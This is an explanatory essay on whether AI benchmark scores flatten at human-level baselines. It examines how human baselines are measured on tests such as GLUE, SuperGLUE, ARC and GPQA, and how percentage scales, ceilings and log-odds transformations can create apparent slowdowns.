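# Whether AI benchmark progress slows at human-level scores

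## What it would mean for progress to bend at human level

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The score is usually a percentage, and many benchmarks come with a human score, which is what some group of people got on the same tasks. When researchers plot the best AI score against time, the line often climbs steeply and then flattens near the human score. The flattening could mean that AI systems improve more slowly once they are about as good as the people whose work they learn from. It could also be a by-product of how percentages, test questions and human scores work, in which case it is weak evidence about the systems.

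GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks from 2018, is a simple example. Some of its questions ask whether a sentence expresses a good or bad opinion, and others ask whether one sentence follows from another. The best model's average score rose from 70.0 at launch to 83.9 by late May 2019, according to *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). To find out how much room for improvement was left, Nangia and Bowman recruited non-experts through crowdsourcing, gave them brief instructions and 20 examples for each task, and scored their answers. The non-experts averaged 87.1.

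The 70.0 and the 83.9 are record scores, the highest scores any AI system had reached on a benchmark by a given date. The line through the record scores is the progress curve. The 87.1 is a human baseline, the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. It is below both a perfect score and the best that people can do, and Nangia and Bowman call it conservative.

Two other levels matter for the shape of the curve. The floor is the score that guessing alone earns, such as 25% on questions with four options. The ceiling is the highest score a fully competent system could get, which is often below 100% because some questions are faulty (for example, the answer key is wrong or the question has no clear answer). Human baselines fall between the two, but their position varies widely from test to test.

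### The charts that put people at 100

Much of the impression of a bend comes from one family of charts. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a platform where people write questions to trip up AI models, plotted several benchmarks on a single axis, with initial performance on each test set to −1 and human performance to 0. Kiela and three co-authors updated the chart in *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), on the blog of the AI company Contextual AI. They specified that the starting point is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* covers twelve benchmarks from 1998 to 2023, from handwritten digits to school mathematics, on a scale from −100 to 0. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by 96 experts, combined the 2021 data with newer tests.

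The numbers are easier to read with the start at 0 and the human baseline at 100, and the picture stays the same:

chart value = 100 × (score − start) / (human − start)

For GLUE in May 2019, this gives 100 × (83.9 − 70.0) / (87.1 − 70.0), or about 81. In roughly a year, AI systems had closed about 81% of the gap between the launch score and the crowdworkers' score.

The formula only shifts and stretches the scores, so it cannot bend a straight line. But it does put every test's human baseline at the same height. If AI scores on ten tests each flatten near the top of the test's range, and people also score near the top on all ten, then all ten lines on the chart level off just above 100. Readers could easily mistake the human baseline for the cause.

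The formula also limits how high a line can rise. On a test that starts from zero and has a human baseline of 90%, a perfect score lands at 100 × 100 / 90, or about 111. If faulty questions limit the best possible score to 95%, the maximum is about 106. A higher starting point raises the maximum, because each point of score then takes up more of the chart's height.

The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), instead divides each year's best score by the human baseline, without subtracting a starting score. The table compares where a perfect score would fall under the two methods. The figures are simple arithmetic, and the starting score for SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, is approximate.

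| Test | Start | Human baseline | Perfect score, start at 0 and people at 100 | Perfect score, as % of human baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imaginary test | 0 | 90 | 111 | 111 |
| SuperGLUE | about 70 | 89.8 | about 150 | 111 |
| GLUE | 70.0 | 87.1 | 175 | 115 |

The GLUE record of May 2019 is 81 by the first method and 96 by the second, so the same system would appear a fair distance from human level on one chart and close to it on the other.

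Neither method accounts for the fact that "human" means different people on different tests. On GLUE it means crowdworkers given 20 examples. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, it means experts with a PhD in the field. On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the *International AI Safety Report* compares AI with a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Baselines can also be inconsistent within one benchmark. SuperGLUE's human scores come from several teams that used different procedures, and *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that these scores are not reliable.

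Kiela and colleagues drew their chart to show that fixed tests stopped being useful too quickly, not that progress was slowing. AI systems had once taken decades to pass the human score on a test and now took a few years. For example, *SuperGLUE* (2019), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reported that its best system scored nearly 20 points below people and predicted that the gaps would be hard to close. Less than two years later, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) listed a Microsoft system at 90.3, against 89.8 for people. According to Contextual AI, scientists and publications went on to use the chart as quick evidence that AI progress was accelerating. The steep part of the lines supports that reading, but a reader could also take the flat part as evidence of limits.

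Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*, an interview about the AI Index's results for 2022, describes minimal progress on most of the benchmarks the team examined. The best score on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, reached 91% in 2021 and rose only 0.1 points the next year. The interviewee attributed this to there being no real improvement left to make. That may well be right, but the plateau alone can't show whether the remaining nine points were out of reach for any system or only for the systems of 2022.

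The team also left some of the flat benchmarks out of its report. When a test no longer distinguishes between systems, researchers commonly replace it, as they replaced GLUE with SuperGLUE, and fewer people submit new systems to the old test. Many curves therefore end soon after they reach the human line, and the chart doesn't show how later systems would have scored.

### A bend in the curve and a slowdown in ability

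An apparent bend is a flattening of the plotted curve near the human baseline, whatever its cause. In a real slowdown, the underlying ability improves more slowly, even after the effects of the scale and the test are removed. Most of the confusion comes from mistaking an apparent bend for a real slowdown.

A benchmark curve can appear to bend at human level even when progress has not slowed. If a system starts at 80% and its developers halve its error rate every year, it scores 90%, then 95%, then 97.5%. The yearly gains shrink from 10 points to 5 to 2.5, so the curve flattens, and if people score 95%, it flattens around human level. Measured by error rate, though, progress is steady. A real slowdown can also go unnoticed if a benchmark has many tasks of about the same difficulty, because a system that is improving more and more slowly can still gain points quickly while it works through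 them.

Saturation is also distinct from a bend at human level. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score so close to each other and to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks, comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on each with the gap that measurement error could produce. They found that 29 were saturated. They left human baselines out of the definition because systems that have reached the human score may still differ measurably from one another.

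Akhtar and colleagues also distinguish saturation from stagnation, where the top systems score close together but well below the ceiling. Stagnation is the more interesting case for the question of a human-level barrier. If systems clustered at the human score on a test with plenty of valid questions still unsolved, that would look like a real slowdown, but it wouldn't prove one, because noisy scoring or an insensitive test can produce the same clustering. The true ceiling is usually unknown, so Akhtar and colleagues use the highest score so far in its place, and they concede that saturation and stagnation are often hard to tell apart.

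Progress can also resume after a flat stretch. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) describes progress curves that grow steadily, level off, or stay flat before a sudden burst. A curve that has been flat for a year may be in the period before a burst.

### Four explanations for the flattening

Three of the explanations are ordinary, in the sense that they would apply to any test and need no special fact about people.

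The percentage scale tends to produce an S-shaped curve. When ability rises steadily, the score typically follows something like a logistic curve, which is steepest halfway between the floor and the ceiling and flattens towards both. Statisticians straighten such a curve by plotting log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. A system with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones has odds of 9, and one with 99 right and 1 wrong has odds of 99, so the rise from 90% to 99% is large on this scale. If the percentage scale is the only cause of the bend, the bend should disappear when the scores are converted to log-odds, with an allowance for the floor and the ceiling.

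A low ceiling on benchmark scores would also make progress bend at human level. If one question in twenty has a wrong answer key, a fully competent system stops at about 95%. The same questions lower people's scores too, which helps to explain why progress can level off so close to the human baseline. If this explanation is right, fixing the questions should raise the score at which progress flattens.

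The mix of tasks can also make progress bend. Systems tend to solve the easier tasks first, and the remaining ones may demand far more ability. Scores then rise more slowly even if ability grows at the same rate as before. In that case, the location of the bend depends on how many tasks of each difficulty the test's makers happened to include.

The fourth explanation is that language models might approach human level and stall there because they learn mainly from text that people wrote. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two prominent AI researchers quoted in Crouse's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (2025), hold that what systems can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit". They propose that systems learn from their own experience instead, and don't conclude that AI must stop at that limit. Even a model that imitates many people can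 outperform each of them under some conditions, for example when their errors are independent, according to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025).

On a single benchmark where people score 90%, all four explanations predict roughly the same picture, and more than one of them can be at work. The cases that separate them are the ones where the human baseline sits far from the top. If people score 50% on a test with sound questions, the scale and the ceiling give no reason for a bend at 50%, whereas a barrier at human level does. (An awkward mix of tasks could still put one there, but it would be a coincidence if this happened on test after test.)

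Open-ended scales, such as a chess rating, a software speed-up factor or a time horizon, are useful for the same reason. They have no maximum score, so a curve can't flatten by reaching one. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a system completes half the time. Understanding AI reports that METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The test used to measure a time horizon can still have too few long tasks.

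### What depends on the answer

AI systems now reach human-level scores on many tests. Stanford HAI reports that the best systems are at or above the human baseline on ImageNet, SuperGLUE and the exam-style benchmark MMLU, and that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, rose from about 60% of the baseline to nearly 100% in a single year. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI systems as rapidly surpassing expert baselines. Scores can pass the human baseline and then rise more slowly, so determining whether progress slows there requires comparing the rate of improvement before and after that point.

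A slowdown at human level across many tests that allow higher scores would support the view that systems trained on human data stop improving near expert performance. Developers could then expect expert-quality work to become cheaper and more plentiful, but not much better than experts' current work. That would matter for forecasts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats everything from a plateau to rapid acceleration as plausible up to 2030, with little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

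Finding no slowdown at human level would count against that view and remove one reason for treating human performance as a special point on the curve. Energy supply or technical obstacles could still slow progress at a level unrelated to human performance. The finding would also apply only to the abilities the tests measure. Kiela and colleagues warned in 2021 that models with "super-human" scores still failed on simple challenge examples and faltered in real-world use.

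## How human baselines are measured and where they fall on the scale

Researchers measure a human baseline with a small experiment. They recruit people, give them some or all of a benchmark's questions, and combine the answers into one score. The researchers' choices can change that score by 30 points or more, a difference often larger than the gap between an AI system's score and "human level".

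ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test from 2019, has two very different human scores. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule connecting each pair and apply it to a new grid. Two people tried the private puzzles and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave the 400 public evaluation puzzles to crowdworkers, who averaged 64.2%. The groups saw different puzzles, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, report that the public evaluation set has generally turned out easier than the private one. An AI system that scored 80% on both sets would be well below the human scores on the private puzzles but well above the crowdworkers' average on the public ones.

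### Who takes the test

Expertise affects human baselines most on specialist tests. GPQA is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that people who held or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even though they spent more than 30 minutes on average with full access to the web. Guessing would get 25%. A system that scores 50% is therefore far above or clearly below human level, depending on which group a chart uses as its baseline.

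Expertise makes less difference to scores on everyday language. CoLA, one of the GLUE tasks, involves judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. Nangia and Bowman report that crowdworkers scored 66.4 and linguistics PhD students 71.3 on a correlation measure with a maximum of 100.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as a common reference group. That would make baselines easier to compare across tests. On a test like GPQA, though, such a group would probably score close to chance, so outscoring it would mean little.

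Practice also raises scores. *See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (2024) gives several human scores for SC-G4, a benchmark built to expose the weaknesses of language models. Undergraduates in English programmes scored 81.0% on their first 20 questions. After training, they averaged 90.2% on a test of 100 questions, or 92.5% without the one person who failed it. They reached 96.7% in the formal annotation that produced the benchmark's answer key. This figure is partly circular, because the answer key is a checked and revised version of the answers being scored.

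A human baseline also depends on how many questions are tested and how many participants quit. An earlier estimate for ARC-AGI-1, based on 40 of its training puzzles, was 83.8%. When LeGris and colleagues tested people on all 400 training puzzles, their estimate was 76.2%. On the harder evaluation set, 242 of their 946 participants left before finishing. The average would have been 55.9% if all the missing answers had been wrong and 68.9% if they had all been right, though LeGris and colleagues consider both extremes unrealistic.

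### Time, tools and instructions

SQuAD, a reading test in which people find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, paid crowdworkers $9 an hour and advised them to complete five questions in two minutes. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, gave qualified biologists up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, paid experts to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours before they saw the task. SQuAD's human score therefore reflects quick work by non-specialists, while the other two are much closer to professional performance.

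Researchers measuring newer baselines also have to decide whether participants may use AI. *ABC-Bench* banned it and checked compliance by reviewing screenshots and comparing people's submissions with AI-generated ones. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents, let participants use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8. *TasteVal* gave people and AI systems the same coding model but didn't let people use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

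A human baseline that allows AI help is useful for deciding whether to replace a working professional, but it complicates a progress chart because human scores will rise as AI assistants improve. If researchers remeasured the baseline every year, AI systems could seem stuck near human level even though both scores were rising.

Instructions can also put people at a disadvantage. One GLUE task, QQP, asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Crowdworkers got 80.4% right and BERT, a language model from Google, got 89.3%. But the crowdworkers had seen 20 examples, while BERT had trained on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the official answers. When they trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, it scored 77.8%, below the crowdworkers. Much of BERT's lead therefore seems to have come from learning how this dataset labels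 its questions.

*SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of the outcomes of scientific experiments, tried to match the conditions for humans and AI systems more closely. Its experts answered each question twice, first without background notes and then with them, because the AI systems were also tested both ways. About three-quarters of the experts had doctorates.

### From many answers to one number

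Suppose five people answer a set of yes-or-no questions, each gets 80% right, and their mistakes are independent. Their average score is 80%. If researchers take the majority answer to each question, the group scores about 94%. If a question counts as solved when anyone gets it right, the score is above 99.9%. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so voting usually helps less than this, but the three scores stay in the same order.

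Human scores on the ARC tests depend on how they are calculated. On the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, crowdworkers averaged 47.8% with one attempt, 60.2% with two and 64.2% with three, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the roughly ten people who tried them. For the successor test, ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues recruited 407 members of the public, who solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by puzzle. The human figure of 100% means that each puzzle in the final test was solved by at least two people, though no individual had to solve them all.

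A human baseline can reasonably be either an average or a best score. *ABC-Bench* uses the mean of its experts' scores, and *TasteVal* uses the best of at least two attempts at each task. A system can beat the average expert long before it beats the best attempt on every task, so the date at which AI "reaches human level" depends on which baseline a benchmark uses.

The scoring rule can also put people at a disadvantage. SQuAD has several human answers to each question, and a system is scored on its best match among them. To score people, researchers take out one of those answers and compare it with the rest, so the person has one fewer answer to match. *MeeQA* (2023), a question-answering test that uses the same method, notes that this makes the two scores incomparable and corrects for it by giving the system one fewer reference answer as well.

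Strict matching lowers human scores further. On *FQuAD* (2020), a French counterpart to SQuAD, the same human answers score 92.1 by word overlap (a measure called F1) and 78.4 by exact match, which leaves more than 20 points above the human score. A system could gain some of those points by learning how the annotators like to phrase things, without reading any better. In *SQuAD* (2016), most mismatches among the human answers came from optional words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough".

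### The baselines behind "superhuman" scores

By 2023, AI systems had beaten the human scores on both versions of SQuAD and on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks (two of the ten are diagnostic sets that don't count towards the average). In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Simone Tedeschi and colleagues traced where those human scores came from and concluded that the claims of superhuman performance lacked adequate support.

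SuperGLUE took four of its human scores from earlier papers and measured the other six. Those six come from majority votes among five crowdworkers, who were paid $23.75 an hour and trained on 30 examples per task. For ReCoRD, a news-reading task, an earlier team paid 2,257 crowdworkers an average of $3.60 an hour. For WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, another team averaged individual scores instead of taking a majority vote.

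On seven of the ten tasks, people answered only 3% to 40% of the questions, while systems answered them all. The smallest share was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where people answered 100 of 3,245 and scored 89.0%. With a random sample of 100, the margin of error on that score is about 6 points either way, so the 3.4-point lead of the best system that Tedeschi and colleagues list could easily be noise.

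Some human baselines still cover only part of a benchmark. The baseline in the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) covers 76% of the Excel questions, because the rest were added after the human test had finished. The people tested had general office skills but no specialist knowledge of the material.

Tedeschi and colleagues also suspect that low pay reduced people's scores. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and the tasks differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pay. Their examples of wrong answer keys are stronger evidence. In one question from MultiRC, another reading task, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so anyone who reads carefully will lose a point. Systems trained on similar data can learn the annotators' habits, and the best one outscored people by 7.8 points on this task.

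WiC is the most interesting task for the question of a human-level barrier because the five best systems all scored between 77.1% and 77.7%, just below the human score of 80.0%. Tedeschi and colleagues put six WiC questions to 25 people at a language technology conference, and the respondents often disagreed. On whether "line" means the same in "the line was dead" and "a dedicated line", 14 said no and 11 said yes; the official answer is yes. Such disagreement makes it doubtful that anyone could have gained all of the remaining 20-odd points, though six questions are too few to establish the ceiling for the whole task.

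The human baseline on SuperGLUE is therefore probably lower than what careful, well-trained people could score. AI scores that level off just above it could still match or fall below a careful person's score. Tedeschi and colleagues note that the evidence doesn't show that people were better than the systems.

Under newer standards, evaluators should report the details that were missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, calls for the number of human participants, their qualifications and resources, how the evaluators recruited them, and how their test differed from the AI system's. If the human figure is neither an average nor the same statistic as the AI score, the evaluators should justify it. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why.

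### Why so many baselines sit near the top

Many human baselines fall between 80% and 97%, largely because of how designers choose questions. Designers tend to drop questions that people disagree about or get wrong, since those questions may be faulty, and this leaves the ones people answer well.

A made-up example shows how much filtering questions by human accuracy can raise the human baseline. In a pool of yes-or-no questions, half are easy enough that 95% of people answer them correctly, and half are hard enough that only 50% do. The average person scores 72.5%. If a question is kept only when at least four of five testers get it right, nearly all the easy questions remain, but fewer than one in five of the hard ones do. New test-takers would then average about 88%, raising the baseline by about 15 points even though people haven't improved.

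Limiting GLUE after the fact to questions on which five crowdworkers all agreed also raised the score of their majority vote, from 87.1 to 93.7. BERT's score rose less, from 80.5 to 83.5.

The makers of SuperGLUE filtered whole tasks. They tested candidates on people and on a system based on BERT, then excluded tasks that were too hard for people without extensive training and tasks where the system came close to the human score or beat it. PAWS-Wiki, which asks whether two sentences are paraphrases, was excluded because people scored 84% and BERT 91.9%. Another excluded task asked for the category of a highlighted word or phrase, and people scored 60.2 on it and BERT 55.0. CommitmentBank, one of the eight tasks included, uses only examples on which annotators agreed more than 80% of the time. *SuperGLUE* reports human scores of 95.8% on CommitmentBank and 100% on two of the other tasks.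 These rules give the progress curve its familiar shape in advance, because scores have to start well below the human score and have little room to rise once they pass it.

Relying on annotators to set the answer key has a similar effect. If the correct answer is whatever most annotators chose, people who think like those annotators will score highly. A system that gave a better answer than the annotators did would lose points for it.

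Some human baselines are 100% by design. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games without instructions. The designers tested each game on people before accepting it. A system's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people, so a system that matches human efficiency beats the test. For TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office jobs, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets the human score at 100% on the assumption that people routinely do such work.

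GPQA Diamond, the version of GPQA that most AI developers report, contains the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Those validators would score 100% on it because of how the questions were chosen, so a meaningful baseline has to come from other experts.

### Which tests leave room above people

The table lists eleven human baselines, all on scales with a nominal maximum of 100. A low baseline leaves real room for models to outscore people only if the questions people miss have valid answers, so the last column takes into account both the baseline and the validity of those answers.

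| Benchmark | Human baseline | Who the people were | Floor | Room above the baseline? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLUE | 87.1 | Crowdworkers, majority of five | Varies by task | Little |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | Mostly crowdworkers, methods vary | 47.1 | Little |
| WiC (part of SuperGLUE) | 80.0 | Annotators without specialist training, averaged | 50 | Unclear, because people dispute the answers |
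| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | 91.2 | Crowdworkers, one answer per question | Near 0 | Little |
| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | 89.5 | Crowdworkers, majority of about five | 48.9 | Little |
| GPQA, full set | 65 | People with or studying for a PhD in the field | 25 | **Yes** |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation set | 64.2 | Crowdworkers, average after three attempts | Near 0 | **Yes** |
| ARC-AGI-1, private set | 97 and 98 | Two people | Near 0 | Almost none |
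| ARC-AGI-2 | 75 on average, 100 as a group | Paid members of the public | Near 0 | **Yes**, above the average person |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 100 | Human testers | Near 0 | None |
| TheAgentCompany | 100 | Nobody (assumed) | Near 0 | None |

Published baselines can change too. The original *SQuAD* paper reported a human F1 of 86.8 for SQuAD 1.1, but *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) listed 91.2. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* used the higher figure when it dated AI passing human performance to September 2018. With the original figure, the date would probably have been earlier.

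The floor affects how much room a baseline really leaves. On SQuAD 2.0, which adds questions that the passage can't answer, a system that declines every question scores 48.9. The human score of 89.5 is therefore about 79% of the way from the floor to 100. On GPQA, where guessing earns 25%, the experts' 65% is only about 53% of the way up, close to the steepest part of a logistic curve. A system with steadily rising ability should therefore be gaining points about as fast as it ever will when it passes the experts. If progress slowed there, the percentage scale would be a poor explanation. (Some of the experts' errors may still reflect problems with the questions. Their score rises to 74% after an adjustment for flaws they identified in retrospect.)

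Nearly every ARC puzzle has been solved by at least one person, which is direct evidence that a capable system could score close to 100%. The average person scores far lower, so the puzzles can reveal a barrier at the average human level. They can't do so at the level of the best people, because scores that stopped rising there would look the same whether AI had hit a barrier or had no puzzles left to solve.

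## Why a percentage score flattens when ability does not

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, so steady improvement in ability adds less and less to the score near the top, even if ability itself has no upper limit. How early the gains shrink, and by how much, depends on how ability translates into right answers.

Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, often describe a test-taker's ability with a single number, θ, and put the difficulty of a test, b, on the same scale. The expected score, p, is then

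p = g + (c − g) · σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. The floor is g and the ceiling is c. When ability equals difficulty, σ is one half, so the score is midway between the floor and the ceiling. The steepness, a, controls how fast the score climbs around that midpoint. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple version of this formula, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, to place 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks on one scale.

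If ability rises at a constant rate r, differentiating the formula gives the speed at which the score rises:

speed = (c − g) · a · r · σ · (1 − σ)

Only σ changes over time. The product σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 when the score is halfway from floor to ceiling, 0.09 when it is 90% of the way, and about 0.01 when it is 99% of the way. The score therefore rises at 36% of its top speed when it is 90% of the way up, and at 4% when it is 99% of the way up. The curve is symmetrical, so the score also rises at 36% of its top speed when it is 10% of the way up.

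### The same progress against two human baselines

Suppose that AI systems improve by one unit of log-odds every six months on a test scored from 0 to 100%. Each unit multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by e, or about 2.7.

| Month | Log-odds | Score | Gain in six months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 6 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 12 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 18 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
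| 24 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 30 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 36 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

The score rises by 38 points in each of the first two years and by 10 in the third, even though ability rises by two units every year.

If the human baseline is 90%, the systems reach it after about 25 months. They gain 35 points in the year before that and fewer than 9 in the year after, so progress seems to slow by three-quarters at human level. If the baseline is 40% and the AI scores are unchanged, the systems reach it in month 10. They gain 32 points in the year before (extending the table back a couple of months) and 43 in the year after, so progress seems to speed up at human level.

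### Straightening the curve

The remedy is to undo the logistic curve. Rearranging the formula shows that (p − g)/(c − p) equals e^(a(θ − b)). Taking logarithms gives

log((p − g) / (c − p)) = a(θ − b)

The left side uses only the score, the floor and the ceiling. The right side is linear in ability, so plotting the left side against time gives a straight line whenever ability rises steadily. In the example, the seven scores become −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The human baselines of 90% and 40% become 2.2 and −0.4, and the line crosses both without changing slope.

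A real slowdown is easier to see in log-odds. Suppose ability had grown only half as fast after month 24, when the score was 88%. The next two scores would have been 92% and 95% instead of 95% and 98%. Both versions flatten on an ordinary chart, and a reader would struggle to tell which one contains a slowdown. In log-odds, the slower version rises by only half a unit every six months after month 24, so the line visibly bends.

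When a score is close to 100%, each extra unit of log-odds divides the error rate by roughly 2.7, so halving the error rate adds about 0.7 units. A system that halves its error rate every year therefore improves at a nearly constant pace in log-odds.

The floor matters on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, skilled non-experts score 34% and experts score 65%. On a log-odds scale with the guessing score of 25% as the floor and 100% as the ceiling, these baselines are at −2.0 and 0.1, a gap of 2.1 units. With a floor of 0%, the gap would shrink to 1.3 units, because much of the non-experts' 34% comes from guessing.

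An error in the ceiling distorts the results more. Suppose the same steady progress is measured on a four-option test where the best possible score is 95%. The scores are 33%, 44%, 60%, 76%, 87%, 92% and 94%. An analyst who converts them to ordinary log-odds, as if the scale ran from 0 to 100%, gets steps of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Because the last step is less than half the size of the largest, the analyst would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

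Setting the ceiling too low has the opposite effect, making steady progress look like a sudden acceleration. If the true ceiling in the first example is 100% and the analyst enters 98.5%, the final step comes out as 2.4 units instead of 1. Log-odds plots are therefore least reliable close to the ceiling, where many human baselines also fall.

### What happens if the curve is not logistic

The logistic curve is an assumption, and other S-shapes are plausible. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the way language models produce answers. A model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. Its loss, L, is the quantity that training reduces, and e^(−L) is roughly the probability that the model gets a token right (ignoring the part of the loss that no model can remove). If an answer takes T tokens and the errors are independent, the whole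 answer is right with probability e^(−LT).

Loss falls as a power of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Writing compute as C, the loss is L = A · C^(−α), where A and α are constants. Accuracy is then

accuracy = e^(−A · T · C^(−α))

This is a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. It rises abruptly from the floor, is steepest at 37%, and approaches the ceiling more gradually. The derivation assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely in real answers because a model can correct an early mistake or build on it. The derivation therefore supports the Gompertz shape but does not prove it.

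The table compares the two shapes when ability rises by the same amount at every step.

| Ability | Logistic score | Gompertz score | Gompertz score in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 12% | 0.1% | −7.4 |
| −1 | 27% | 7% | −2.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 37% | −0.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 69% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 88% | 87% | 1.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 98% | 4.0 |

If the true curve is Gompertz, the log-odds plot starts steeply and then bends, which looks like a slowdown in ability. Almost all of that false slowdown happens in the lower half of the scale. From 69% upwards, the steps are 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0 log-odds units. This error therefore has little effect when comparing the rates of progress at 75% and 95%, but it does distort a comparison between 10% and 95%.

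An S-curve based on the normal distribution approaches the ceiling faster than a logistic curve does, so its log-odds plot would bend upwards and look like an acceleration. *EdgeBench* (2026), which measures how AI agents' scores rise as they work on a task, compared four S-curves on its 134 tasks and found that a logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of working time fit best. That result concerns a single agent's score over hours of work, so it doesn't settle which shape fits the scores of successive models.

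Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The two versions fit about equally well, with the straight line explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores and the logistic curve 86.4%. A large collection of benchmark scores can therefore be consistent with very different behaviour near the ceiling. In both versions, scores stop rising at the top of the scale even if ability keeps rising.

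Log-odds may not be the right thing to care about, because a percentage score can be a fair measure of usefulness even if it is a poor measure of how fast ability is growing. In the derivation by Fogelson and colleagues, halving the error rate near the top takes a fixed multiple of compute, about 90 times as much under a widely used estimate of how loss falls with compute. Going from 95% to 97.5% would therefore take the same multiple as going from 90% to 95%, but add half as many points. Whether the second step is worth as much as the first depends on the use. It may be worth very little to someone who checks every answer anyway, but for someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised, it halves the number of failures.

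### Why early data fit many different curves

A logistic curve is almost exponential well below its midpoint, so it is hard to predict from early scores where it will level off. Imagine two tests on which ability rises by one unit every six months. The first has a ceiling of 100%, and its first three scores are 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9%. The second has a ceiling of only 50% but slightly easier tasks, and its first three scores are 1.8%, 4.5% and 10.7%. Ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Two years after the third score, the score is 88% on the first test and 47% on the second.

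Ho and colleagues had a related problem with the newest and hardest benchmarks in their data. Few models had scored well on them, so most of the scores came from the flat lower part of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated these benchmarks' difficulty. The same doubt applies to other turning points, such as in the S-curve that *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits to METR's time horizons.

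The shape of a curve can be hard to identify even when the curve is nearly complete, because there are few record scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record scores on five benchmarks, with 7 to 10 points for each benchmark. He compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (lower is better).

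On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve got 16.7, the Gompertz curve 16.8 and the straight line 29.6. The record scores there clearly bend, but they don't show which of the two S-shaped curves is better. On MMLU, all three were within about one point of each other. The straight line did best on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, although it can't be right for long because it would soon pass 100%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the Gompertz curve did best, but its estimated ceiling was 104%, which no system could reach.

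Krakauer's estimated ceilings for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, 94% and 92%, are at least possible. But the 104% estimate shows that an estimated ceiling can be wrong by a few points, which is enough to create or hide a slowdown in the log-odds. Checking the questions is a safer way to find the ceiling than inferring it from the shape of the curve.

### Scores against training compute

If the percentage scale causes the flattening, scores should follow S-curves when plotted against a measure of the effort behind a model that doesn't depend on human performance. Training compute is the obvious choice. Researchers use its logarithm because each further step of improvement tends to require multiplying the compute.

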